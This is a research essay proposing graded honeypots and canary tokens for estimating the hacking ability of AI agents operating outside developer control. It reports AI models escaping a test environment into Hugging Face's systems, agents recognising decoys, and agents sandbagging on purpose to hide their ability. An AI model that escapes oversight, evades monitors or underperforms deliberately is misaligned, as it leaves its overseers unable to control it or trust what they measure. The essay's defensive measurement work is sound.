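# Estimating the abilities of an AI agent outside monitoring from its attacks on graded decoy systems

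## The problem and the tools: loose agents, honeypots and canary tokens

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it act on a computer. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or its budget runs out. A *loose agent* is one that acts on outside systems while no developer or operator is monitoring or controlling it. It may have escaped, someone may have released it on purpose, or its owner may have abandoned it.

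Loose agents may attack computers. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. Defenders can place *decoys* among the possible targets. These are systems, files or credentials that have no legitimate use and that record any contact. Graded decoys are a set built at different levels of difficulty. The proposal is to estimate an agent's skill from how far it gets through such a set, and to repeat the estimate over time to see whether the agent is improving.

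### Why a loose agent cannot sit an ordinary test

A tester needs control of the model to run an ordinary capability test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had that control in the tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its staff knew which three models they were testing and chose the target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. They switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for inability.

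They could also repeat the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Repetition matters because a single success is compatible with almost any success rate. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

Nobody can set a loose agent a task or run it again from the same starting point, and outsiders may not know which model it is, what tools it has or how much computing power it can use. If they identify the model, they can test another copy, but that copy won't have the same harness, computing power or accumulated notes, so its score may be quite different from what the loose agent would get.

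One way to learn about an agent's abilities is to ask it. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *We found a Chinese fleet*. They studied a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese mapping service. The researchers put invisible text on their own website, where agents would read it, and some agents wrote back. One described its environment in general terms but declined to give details of its processes and network, citing security. Some identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but the researchers think they were probably mistaken. The extraction attempts were more informative. Most failed, and the traces showed which workarounds the agents had tried.

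Outsiders will usually have less evidence than an operator's own investigators. After the July intrusion, three researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A loose agent may have no operator holding its records and no premises to visit. In that case, outsiders can study only its attacks on systems with good logging.

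### Honeypots and canary tokens

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer or service that a visitor can attack and, to some depth, enter. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (Nawrocki, Wählisch and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition, from the security researcher Lance Spitzner: a decoy resource "whose value lies in being probed, attacked or compromised". Since a honeypot has no real users, every connection to it is suspect, and the analyst doesn't have to pick the attack out of ordinary traffic. But a honeypot yields no information if nobody attacks it.

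A *canary token* is a decoy credential, file or link, smaller than a honeypot, that raises an alert when someone uses it. A defender might leave a fake cloud password in a configuration file. The alert gives the defender little more than which token was used, when, and from what address, but it can come from somewhere the defender has no honeypot. A visitor may copy the password, leave, and try it a week later from another machine. Usage varies, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, calls whole honeypots "canaries" when they serve to reveal a breach in progress.

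"Honeypot" has another meaning in AI safety. Anthropic's Siren, described in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), places agents in realistic simulations that tempt them to misbehave, to test whether they will. Graded decoys are meant to measure how well an agent can attack once it has started.

Security researchers sort honeypots by how much a visitor can do inside them:

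- **Low interaction.** Software imitates a service and gives minimal replies. *Honeypot Implementation in a Cloud Environment* (2023) has the example of an imitation of SSH, the standard remote-login service. It can record the usernames and passwords that a visitor guesses.
- **Medium interaction.** The imitation is good enough to draw out a next move. In the same work's example, a fake Microsoft web server replies in the way a worm expects, so the defender can capture whatever the worm sends next.
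- **High interaction.** The visitor gets a real operating system. The defender can record every command, every file the visitor opens and any program it brings along. The risk is highest here too, because an attacker who takes over a real machine may use it against others.

Nawrocki and colleagues call this classification rather academic, and note that many practitioners distinguish only low from high interaction. The difference between those two is large, though. In *A Pointillist Approach for Comparing Honeypots*, Pouget and Holz ran one of each on the same network for ten weeks in 2004, with three machines in each. The counts of attacks were nearly equal, 7,150 on the high-interaction system and 7,364 on the low. But the high-interaction system received 480,684 packets, 40 times as many as the other, largely because many attacks went after services that the simpler system didn't imitate.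 The low-interaction system was good enough for counting attacks, but studying what an attacker does after the first exchange requires a high-interaction one.

A honeypot's interaction level is different from its difficulty. A real operating system with the password "admin" is a high-interaction honeypot that a beginner can enter, while an imitation login page that rejects every password is a low-interaction honeypot that no one can enter. The interaction level limits how much skill a visitor can show, and the defences determine how much skill it needs. A graded set therefore has to vary the defences while leaving enough behind each of them for visitors to show their skill. Realism matters as well, since *SoK* cites experts who doubt that low-interaction honeypots will ever convince a skilled human attacker. If capable agents are equally hard to fool, low-interaction decoys would lose the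 visitors whose ability most needs measuring.

### Ability, sophistication, intent and harm

An analyst may want to learn four different things from a honeypot log. *Ability* is what the agent can do when it tries, with its present tools and computing budget. *Sophistication* is how advanced the observed attack looks. *Intent* is what the agent was trying to achieve, and *harm* is the damage that followed.

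Honeypot researchers have long distinguished some of these. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* recommends McGrew's attack profile, which has separate entries for motivation, breadth and depth (how many machines the attack affected, and how badly), sophistication, and concealment. Sophistication here means the level of expertise the attack requires. The profile has no entry for the attacker's ability. That's reasonable, since it describes an attack, but ability then has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong. An expert who finds an unsecured machine will take the easy way in, and the log will show an attack that required no expertise.

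Harm is a similarly poor guide to ability, because an attacker with a leaked administrator password can ruin a company without any skill. Speed can mislead too. In late 2026 Amazon described an AI agent that carried out 94 intrusion actions in 12.7 minutes inside one of its decoys (reported in 林, 2026, *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*). The count alone doesn't show how hard any of those actions was.

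In a hypothetical case, a defender puts a server online with a password from a public list of common passwords. Behind it is a second machine that a skilled person would need eight hours to break into. One night, the log shows that an intruder logged in at 02:14, ran eleven commands that listed files and read a configuration file, scanned the second machine, and disconnected at 02:31.

Suppose the visitor was agent A, which can defeat defences that would take a skilled person up to two hours. It scanned the second machine, recognised nothing it could exploit, and gave up. Or suppose it was agent B, which can defeat defences that would take that person forty hours. It found the database password it wanted in the configuration file, ran a routine scan of the second machine, and left. Both visits would produce the same log, down to the second. An analyst who concludes that the visitor passed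 the easy machine and failed the eight-hour one would be right about A but would underestimate B by a factor of at least five.

Statisticians would call this log a *censored observation*, a record that ends before anyone learns the outcome, as when a patient moves away during a clinical trial. If the visitor had launched six different exploits at the second machine and all had failed, the case for agent A would be much stronger, though not conclusive, since an agent can fail on purpose. More commands of the kind already in the log wouldn't help, because they don't show that the visitor was trying to break in.

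### Reading an attack as a test score

In a graded decoy system, the defender builds several *tiers* of difficulty and rates each in human time, meaning how long a skilled person needs to get past it. If a visitor gets past the ten-minute and two-hour tiers but stops at the two-day tier, a naive estimate of its ability would be somewhere between two hours and two days.

Existing honeypots produce counts that resemble a skill distribution, with a few experts at the top. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a decoy that researchers ran from May to July 2026. It was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 used the protocol, 24 went on to exploit the server, and 4 tried to escape from the container, the sealed-off environment in which it ran. These counts don't separate skill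 from interest, because the server required no password. A source that used the protocol and went no further may have lacked skill, or it may have been cataloguing servers and had no interest in this one. Graded decoys would put an obstacle of known difficulty between one stage and the next, so that getting further takes skill as well as interest.

Even in a formal test, a designer's difficulty labels may not match what a model finds difficult. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges that it had labelled by difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and none of the Elite, but did better on the Hard challenges than the Medium ones, at 39%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard, at 14%, 15% and 17%. A decoy operator who trusted such labels could therefore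 rank visitors wrongly.

Irregular knew what its model had attempted, but a decoy operator sees only the agents that chose to visit. These may differ from the agents that stayed away, and no one has told them to try their best. An agent may leave a machine alone because it has no use for it, whereas a student who leaves an exam question blank probably couldn't answer it. Getting past a two-day defence is therefore good evidence of at least that much ability, barring luck or a password obtained elsewhere, but stopping in front of one is only weak evidence of a limit.

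Suspicion can also distort an agent's score. An exam candidate knows that it's an exam and wants to pass, but an agent that suspects a decoy has reason to leave or to perform below its ability on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI hacking tool, Rouxii, that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19% without them. The gap suggests that the skill depends heavily on what an agent has read or been told, and a loose agent with internet access can read about honeypots. If more capable agents are also more suspicious, the best ones will tend to leave earliest, and a score that ignores this will rank them near the bottom.

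### Who would run graded decoys, and what for

Cloud providers are the obvious candidates to run graded decoys, because they own the address space and already operate decoys at scale. SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets* reports that Amazon's MadPot system observes more than 100 million potential threat interactions a day, of which about 500,000 get far enough for Amazon to classify them as malicious. Amazon has used the results to block attackers, to warn a customer targeted by the Russian group Sandworm, and to help the authorities identify the Chinese group Volt Typhoon. Amazon acknowledges that attackers know such systems exist and change their techniques in response.

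Governments can also deploy decoys widely. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out to build an evidence base for decoys at national scale, with targets that included, according to GBHackers, 5,000 honeypots on the UK internet and 2,000,000 tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports evidence from that work that attackers become less confident once they know an organisation runs honeypots. This helps defence but makes ability harder to measure, because a less confident attacker shows less of what it can do. An operator can get a cleaner estimate by not announcing its honeypots, which 90% of organisations prefer anyway.

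Decoys cost less to run, but researchers may wait a long time for AI agents to attack them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes vulnerable servers that were set up for Palisade Research and contained hidden instructions only a language model would be likely to follow. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attempts. The rate is probably higher now because AI agents have become far more capable and more common. Still, eight agents spread over five or six tiers of decoys would support almost no conclusions.

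AI companies have a different reason to want an estimate, because they already tie their safeguards to measured ability. Under OpenAI's framework, one way a model reaches the "Critical" level is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A company that feared one of its models was loose would want to know whether the agent had reached that level, given any tools it had picked up since. Everyone else would want to know which defences will hold. If a loose agent regularly gets past two-hour tiers, any system with two-hour defences needs urgent work. Repeated failures at two-day tiers would justify a calmer response, at least until the next estimate.

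### Near neighbours of the method

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a deployment of the complete method, which would put calibrated tiers on the open internet and estimate the ability of the agents that visit. Searches of preprints and news found several projects that do part of it. Reworr's honeypot detects AI agents but doesn't grade them. *Say Shibboleth* identifies the model and harness behind an attack but doesn't measure how capable they are together. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tests them against known, leading AI agents in a controlled network and scores whether each decoy technique stops an agent or only slows it down.

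*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) sorts attacking agents into four tiers by how long they persist after meeting resistance and how much they disclose about themselves. Attackers in its "paranoid" tier give up early and stay silent, and the paper treats them as harmless because they are the least effective. They are harmless to that honeypot, but Agent B from the invented case would look much the same, and its next target might be a real machine.

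GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, came closest to a graded layout. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) describes the company's three kinds of MCP decoy: one open to anybody, one that required a key, and one with a key deliberately left exposed. None of them received any exploitation attempts aimed at the protocol, so the deployment produced no MCP attacks to score.

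## Choosing a scale of attacker skill

Grading decoys requires first deciding what the grades measure. Borrowing one of the scales that threat analysts already use to rate attackers would save work, but analysts designed those scales for people, usually people in organisations, and most require information that a decoy log doesn't contain.

"Sophistication", the usual word for what these scales rate, also has a poor reputation in the field. According to *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2018), calling an attacker sophisticated can win headlines and help a breached company argue that no defence could have worked and that it therefore owes nobody anything. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a well-organised and often state-backed intruder.) The paper argues against using sophistication as the main measure of attackers in technical research.

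### Labels for people and organisations

OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2021), a standard format in which organisations exchange information about threats, has a seven-step vocabulary for an attacker's skill. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by a task force advising the US Department of Defense, had set out six tiers, and several of the STIX definitions match them almost word for word.

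| STIX level | What the attacker can do | Closest Defense Science Board tier, by wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs tools without understanding them | No counterpart |
| Minimal | Uses well-known scripts against known weaknesses | I |
| Intermediate | Uses existing attack toolkits proficiently and plans the attack | Between I and II |
| Advanced | Writes its own tools for publicly known flaws | II |
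| Expert | Attacks unknown flaws too, with tools made from scratch | III |
| Innovator | Works in a well-funded team that discovers flaws and invents attacks | IV |
| Strategic | Is a state that plants flaws in products before customers receive them | V |

Tier VI, which has no STIX counterpart, is for states that combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence capabilities.

A decoy log can supply some of what an analyst needs to pick a level. It shows which flaw the visitor attacked, and the analyst can check whether that flaw was already public. It may also show whether the visitor used a tool that anyone can download. But it won't show how many people were involved or who paid them, and the upper levels depend on both.

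That dependence is odd in STIX, because OASIS explicitly keeps skill separate from resources. It does so with good reason, since a brilliant attacker may have almost no resources and a beginner may have those of an organised crime ring. Yet the definition of an innovator includes being well funded and working in a team, and only a state can be strategic, so a brilliant attacker working alone with no money can't be rated above expert. This is probably because the definitions came from the older scale, which included money by design.

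The Defense Science Board assigned each tier the nominal investment needed to operate there. It separates Tier III from Tier IV largely by the size and organisation of the team, and Tier V from Tier VI largely by how many operations a state can run at once. In one of its examples of the top tiers, Soviet engineers replaced a bar inside IBM typewriters with a device that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. Sixteen of these typewriters reached US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. A decoy on the internet can't record an attack like that, so the method can't measure the top of this scale, however able the visitor is.

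A different problem with the lower tiers is that attackers may use tools more advanced than they could build themselves. The task force notes that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools that others built and exposed, and that attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000 at the time. It also expects some states to use outside groups as proxies, giving those groups capabilities above their own tier. An analyst who sees an advanced tool in a log therefore learns more about the skill of whoever wrote it than about the skill of whoever ran it.

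*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, rates operations instead of attackers. It defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to help AI companies decide how heavily to guard their models. OC3 covers criminal hacker groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, which can run more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Such an operation is comparable to 1,000 experts spending years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion.

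An intelligence agency could run an OC4 operation and an OC5 operation in the same week with equally skilled staff, but put more effort into the second. OC3 is an even less suitable model for a skill scale because it includes employees with valid passwords, who may be unable to hack anything. RAND grouped these employees with professional criminals because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That grouping is sensible for planning a security budget, but it doesn't help an operator estimate what a visitor can do.

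The hardest decoys would also be difficult to grade by OC level. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought defences designed for OC3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### A score for a single attack

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, scored individual attacks. Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2014), in *Targeted Threat Index*, studied 817 suspicious emails that ten civil society organisations had received over about four years. Most of these organisations worked on human rights in China and Tibet. The formula, as Citizen Lab's *Targeted Threats Index* (2013) gives it, has two factors:

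score = targeting sophistication × technical sophistication multiplier

The first factor, the base value, runs from 0 to 5 and rates how well the sender tailored the email to its recipient. The second, a multiplier, rates the malicious software and can at most double the base value. Targeted attacks score between 1 and 10.

*Communities @ Risk* describes an email that a Tibetan organisation received on January 11, 2011, about an annual review of human rights in Tibet. The attachment was a program disguised as a video of a speech by the Dalai Lama. The analysts gave the targeting a 2 and the software a multiplier of 1.25, for a score of 2.5.

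A better-tailored email can raise the score more than better malware can. The same program in a perfectly tailored email would have scored 5 × 1.25 = 6.25, while the best possible malware in the original email would have scored 2 × 2 = 4. About a year later the same organisation received two more emails with the same family of malware. This time the attachments exploited a known software flaw, but the two factors were again 2 and 1.25, so the score didn't change.

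The index's emphasis on targeting suited its purpose. Hardy and colleagues found that the malware was technically fairly simple, that the attackers had put more effort into deceiving the recipients, and that the combined score picked out the most dangerous emails better than technical sophistication alone. But the index gives zero to any attack that isn't targeted, even if the malware is excellent, so an agent outside monitoring that broke into whatever servers it came across would always score zero.

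The targeting score is also hard to use with decoys because a person has to assign it. Citizen Lab's *Targeted Threat Index* (2013) explains that software can't judge targeting, because the judge must know the subject matter well. Human judges can manage the emails of ten organisations, but a network of decoys that receives thousands of visits a day needs a score that a program can compute from the log.

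### Scoring behaviour inside a honeypot

Researchers at the University of Maryland built a score of attacker skill that uses only the log. *Characterizing Attackers and Attacks* (Salles-Loustau, Berthier and colleagues, 2011) reports 211 attack sessions recorded on honeypots over 167 days. *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior* (Sobesto, 2015), a thesis by a member of the team, describes the study in more detail.

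The honeypots accepted remote logins over SSH. A visitor who had guessed between 150 and 200 passwords got in, whatever the last guess was, so entry required persistence and no skill. The same visitor could go on to obtain a second and a third honeypot, each with a more restricted network:

- The first honeypot had no network restrictions.
- The second blocked the main port for IRC, a chat system through which attackers often controlled hacked machines.
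- The third blocked everything except five common services.

The team expected skilled attackers to try to remove the restrictions. It scored each attacker on ten criteria, which cover four kinds of behaviour:

- **Staying unnoticed:** deleting logs, restoring deleted files so that nobody notices a gap, and removing downloaded tools after use.
- **Looking around:** checking for other users and checking the system.
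- **Knowing the tools:** editing a tool's configuration, changing the system so that the tool works, and choosing tools that suit the machine.
- **Keeping the machine:** changing the password and creating a new account.

An attacker's score for deleting logs, restoring files or checking for other users is the fraction of its sessions in which it did so. Its score on each of the other seven criteria is 0 or 1. Suppose an attacker has four sessions, deletes the logs in two of them and checks for other users in all four. It also checks the system, changes the password and installs tools that suit the machine. Its total score is 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.5 out of 10.

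The study's 39 attackers scored 5.4 on average. The team had inferred that 73 internet addresses belonged to these 39 attackers, partly from the rhythm of their typing. Scores did not seem to depend on which honeypot an attacker was using. Sobesto concluded that honeypots with very different configurations don't necessarily attract different types of attacker.

The study wasn't a fair test of graded decoys. Its restrictions limited what a visitor could do with a machine it already had access to, and Sobesto was unsure that the attackers had noticed them. Every attacker also met the three honeypots in the same order, so differences between honeypots could reflect which attackers came back. A graded set would put the obstacle between the visitor and something it wants, where the visitor would almost certainly notice it.

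The team had no independent knowledge of any attacker's skill, so it could only check whether the score's criteria agreed with one another. Attackers who created a new account averaged 7.7, compared with 5.4 overall, and Sobesto takes this as support for the criterion. Part of the gap is automatic, because creating an account is itself worth a point. About 15% of attackers did it, so if the criterion were unrelated to the other nine, those attackers would still beat the overall average by 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 points. The actual gap was 2.3 points, so roughly 1.45 points reflect an association with the other criteria. This is some evidence that the score is coherent, but it rests on only about six of the 39 attackers, and a coherent score may still measure something other than skill.

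Checking for other users was nearly useless as a criterion of skill, because about 95% of attackers did it. Their average score was 5.5, almost the same as the average for all attackers. For the same reason, exam designers drop questions that nearly every candidate gets right.

Other honeypot studies do not provide a tested skill score. *Concept for real time attacker profiling with honeypots* proposes a "skill based attacker maturity model" that would classify intruders by their actions in a simulated corporate network, but presents it as a theoretical concept. Valeros, Rigaki and Garcia (2023), in *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots*, sorted 265,423 source addresses into four profiles by how many honeypots and services each one contacted. These counts measure breadth, so even a crude scanner that tries every port on every machine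 would fall into the most active group, the "driven explorers".

In *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots*, Shamsi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe attackers' sophistication in words. Between 2019 and 2021, they imitated five kinds of service, including remote login, a database and a printer. One database attacker knew enough to search for hidden tables, then deleted everything and left a ransom note offering to return data it had never copied.

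The best candidates for sophisticated attackers were a small set of addresses that appeared once after each restart of the honeypots and never came back, which may mean that the visitors had recognised a decoy. These visitors left no session activity, so under the Maryland criteria they would have scored zero or received no score.

### Why the signs mislead for an AI agent

In people, the signs of skill on these scales tend to occur together. Someone who can write an exploit has usually spent years around computers and learned how to plan an intrusion and clean up after it. A language model acquires its abilities differently, and can be excellent at one of these things and poor at another.

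Typing is the clearest case. Shamsi and colleagues tried to identify human visitors by checking for backspaces and pauses between keystrokes, and flagged 46 sessions out of about 2.6 million successful logins. An agent usually sends a whole command at once, without typing errors, so the backspace rule would class it with the simplest scripts. The pause rule might class it as a person, since a model can take several seconds to produce its next command. Neither result would indicate the agent's skill, because an agent can type perfectly and still spend an hour attacking a service that isn't there.

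The Maryland team also measured how often attackers pasted commands. It counted a command as pasted if its keystrokes arrived less than 100 milliseconds apart on average, which is faster than a skilled typist can manage. The share of pasted commands was 3% among the lowest-scoring attackers and 59% among the highest. Sobesto suggests that skilled attackers prepare their commands in advance, or that some attackers paste in a sophisticated attack they don't understand. For AI agents the share would be close to 100% at every level of skill, so it would not distinguish skilled agents from unskilled ones.

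Losing tool-writing as a sign of skill is more serious, because both label scales rely on it. STIX uses it to separate advanced attackers from intermediate ones, which is reasonable for people because they need a background in software development to write their own tools. A language model can write a working script in seconds and correctly describe what it does, which gets it past the lower levels, where attackers don't understand their tools. An agent could therefore earn the label "advanced" within a minute of arriving, even if it then shows no sense of which machine is worth attacking or when to give up on an approach, because planning has no level of its own above intermediate.

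Working hours are also a poor guide to an agent's skill. If an intrusion continues for three days without a break, an analyst may reasonably suspect several people working in shifts, and hence an organisation with staff and money. But a single agent can work continuously for as long as it is left running, so the same pattern does not imply an organisation behind it.

Team size is harder to dismiss, because extra copies of an agent help when success is partly luck. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of getting past a defence, a hundred copies have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But a hundred copies aren't equivalent to a hundred specialists, since they all know the same things and tend to get stuck in the same places. If they all fail for the same reason, extra copies don't help. An analyst can't tell from the number of copies which situation applies, but a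 record of which defences they got past does reflect the difference.

A loose agent may be highly skilled but have no money, because it runs on stolen computing power or on machines that somebody forgot to turn off. The Defense Science Board's scale would put it near the bottom for lack of investment. Ability depends on the agent's present computing budget, so a lack of money should lower the estimate only to the extent that it makes the agent stop thinking early. If the agent gets past a hard defence on a tiny computing budget, that success should still count in full.

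Several of the Maryland criteria measure what the attacker wants rather than how skilled it is. Changing the password and creating an account make sense for an attacker that plans to keep control of the machine. In the hypothetical case of agents A and B, the visitor would score about 1 out of 10, for checking the system, whichever agent it was.

### Human time as the unit

An operator can measure the obstacles a visitor overcomes instead of rating its style. A tier's human time can be defined as the median time a group of security professionals take to get past it, using ordinary public tools on a system they haven't seen before. The median can be calculated even when some testers fail. If three of five testers get in after 3, 5 and 8 hours and the other two are still stuck after 40, the median is 8 hours, but the average can't be calculated because two of the times are unknown.

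Human time, meaning how long a person needs to clear a tier, is a property of the defence, so the operator can measure it before any visitor arrives. It doesn't depend on how long the visit lasts, so an agent that clears an eight-hour tier in four minutes still gets credit for an eight-hour tier. The four minutes may help show how quickly a defender would have to react.

Measuring skill in hours also allows arithmetic that labels don't. Eight hours is four times two hours, but nobody can say whether the step from intermediate to advanced is larger than the step from advanced to expert. Suppose an agent can get past half-hour tiers in January and four-hour tiers in July. That is an eightfold rise in six months, or one doubling every two months. If every tier contained publicly known flaws that existing toolkits could exploit, an analyst using STIX could have rated the agent "intermediate"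 in both months and reported no change.

The labels can't be translated into hours because the times they cover overlap too much. A professional might find an unknown flaw in a badly written web application in an afternoon but need many months to find one in a well-tested browser, and both would count as expert work. Exploiting a public flaw can take ten minutes with a ready-made tool, or weeks if the attacker has to write the exploit. An expert task that takes an afternoon can therefore be easier than an advanced task that takes several weeks.

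RAND's levels come closest to this approach because their definitions count people and time. Human time measures effort, but not payroll, budget or the access that a state has built up over decades. It therefore can't describe an operation like the one against the typewriters, which depended more on access than on hours of hacking.

Human time depends on the tester's specialism. An expert in web applications may need two days for a network problem that a network specialist solves in about an hour, so the operator has to say who the testers were and use the same kind of people for every tier. Testing is also expensive, since five people working on a forty-hour tier need up to 200 hours of skilled labour and the result covers only one decoy.

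More fundamentally, tasks that take people the same time may not be equally hard for agents. One four-hour tier might require finding a single mistake in thousands of lines of configuration, which a language model could do in a minute. Another might require noticing that an unusual login page behaves strangely, and the same model might never get past it. Irregular's difficulty labels mismatched GPT-6 Astra's results in the same way. Replacing the labels with hours makes the scale clearer but doesn't remove the mismatch, so the operator also has to test the tiers on agents whose ability is known.

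The scale also has an upper limit. If none of five professionals gets past a tier in forty hours each, the operator knows only that the tier's human time is more than forty hours. An agent that beats the tier has shown an ability above forty hours, but the operator can't say how far above. As agents overtake the professionals who set the times, more of the interesting results will fall in this range above forty hours.

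Even so, hours of human time are the better unit for estimating an agent's ability. A decoy can record everything the estimate requires, and the estimate doesn't depend on whether the visitor resembles a human attacker. It also shows how much an agent has improved. An operator can still note the STIX label of each visit, which takes little effort and helps when sharing reports with organisations that use the format.

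## Building decoys of graded difficulty

Suppose an operator wants five tiers of decoys that take a skilled person 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 16 hours and 64 hours to get past. Each tier takes four times as long as the one below it, so the set covers a 256-fold range of ability. An agent whose ability doubled every two months would move up one tier about every four months. Closer spacing would reveal improvement sooner, but the operator would have to build and time more decoys. A single tester would already need about 85 hours to get through these five.

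### The skill each tier tests

Computer security teachers have already built a graded set of this kind. *BREW* (2015) describes a deliberately breakable web application for university courses, with planted flaws in stages of rising complexity. The more complex flaws are harder to find or exploit. The best students usually solved at most one stage-four flaw in a semester, and some had never been solved.

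A decoy operator can make tiers harder in the same two ways:

| Human time | Main skill | What the visitor faces |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Noticing an exposed credential | A working password sits in a readable file, among many ordinary files |
| 1 hour | Recognising a known flaw | An outdated program has a publicly documented flaw, but the usual exploit needs adapting |
| 4 hours | Combining two weaknesses | Neither of two minor flaws gives access by itself |
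| 16 hours | Finding an unknown flaw | A small program, written for the decoy, has a flaw that no public source describes |
| 64 hours | Finding an unknown flaw and defeating a protection | A larger program hides a subtler flaw, and a safeguard blocks the obvious way to exploit it |

These times are only targets until people have attacked the decoys. Because the tiers test different skills, an agent that reads code very well but rarely connects two clues might fail the 4-hour tier and pass the 16-hour one. With one decoy per tier, the operator couldn't tell whether the agent lacked a skill or had missed something on that machine.

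Several versions of each tier would help, partly because fresh versions stop an agent from reusing an earlier solution. *URSID* (Besson, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that could produce such versions. The user describes an attack route in general terms, such as finding a badly protected credential and using it to log in elsewhere, and the tool turns this into several networks with different specific weaknesses. Two versions of one route may not be equally hard, so testers have to time each of them.

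For the hardest tiers, the operator could instead install ordinary, up-to-date software and plant no flaw. Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, the test suite whose difficulty labels matched GPT-6 Astra's results poorly. Zero Energy, the simulated company network, has no planted route either. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models got in by routes that its builders hadn't intentionally placed. Real software makes a realistic target, but nobody can time a route before it has been found. A visitor that breaks in also learns of a flaw that it can exploit on other people's machines. The two hardest tiers in the table therefore use programs that nobody else runs, even though an unfamiliar program may look a little odd.

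Accidental openings can make a tier much easier than its label indicates. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start in Zero Energy. If a specialist institute can make that mistake in its hardest test, a decoy operator can too. A forgotten test account, for example, may turn a 64-hour tier into a 15-minute one. The log records which route a visitor took, so the operator can partly correct for such openings by scoring the visit by the difficulty of that route.

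### One chain or separate machines

The operator can link the tiers in a chain, so that each one hides the credential for the next. The visitor then can't skip a tier, and the chain resembles a real intrusion. Besson and colleagues give a precise way to specify such a chain. They define a visitor's position as a machine and a user account on it, and each step lists the data it requires and the data it yields. In their example, a visitor who controls a machine called Bear finds a secret there that opens Bob's account on a machine called Raccoon.

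When decoys are chained, the first failure ends the test. Suppose an agent has GPT-6 Astra's success rates of 63%, 30% and 39% on Irregular's Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and it visits a chain of three such tiers 100 times, with independent attempts. About 63 visits would reach the Medium tier, 19 would reach the Hard tier and 7 would clear it. If each tier were on a separate machine and the agent attacked each one 100 times, it would clear the Hard tier about 39 times. An operator who counted only completed chains would therefore badly underestimate the agent's ability on the Hard tier. The operator could instead estimate its success rate from the 19 visits that reached that tier, but with much less certainty than from 100.

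An agent that rarely fails at any single step can still fail most long chains. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in tests at the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of separate expert-level tasks on average but completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company in only 2 of 10 attempts. An agent with a 95% chance of success at every step would complete all 32 about 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a low completion rate doesn't imply that any one step is beyond the agent's ability.

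A chain does test whether an agent can combine its skills. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must perform them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Tests of single tasks therefore seem more likely to overestimate the operational risk from such an agent, although Irregular concludes that they underestimate it.

A set of separate machines resembles the format that *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) calls Jeopardy-style, in which participants face a series of separate challenges. Contestants try as many as they can because they want points, but an agent that can see all five machines may enter the easiest and ignore the rest. Its choices may also depend on its skill. A capable agent might recognise within a minute that the 64-hour machine isn't worth the effort, while a weaker one might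 spend hours attacking it.

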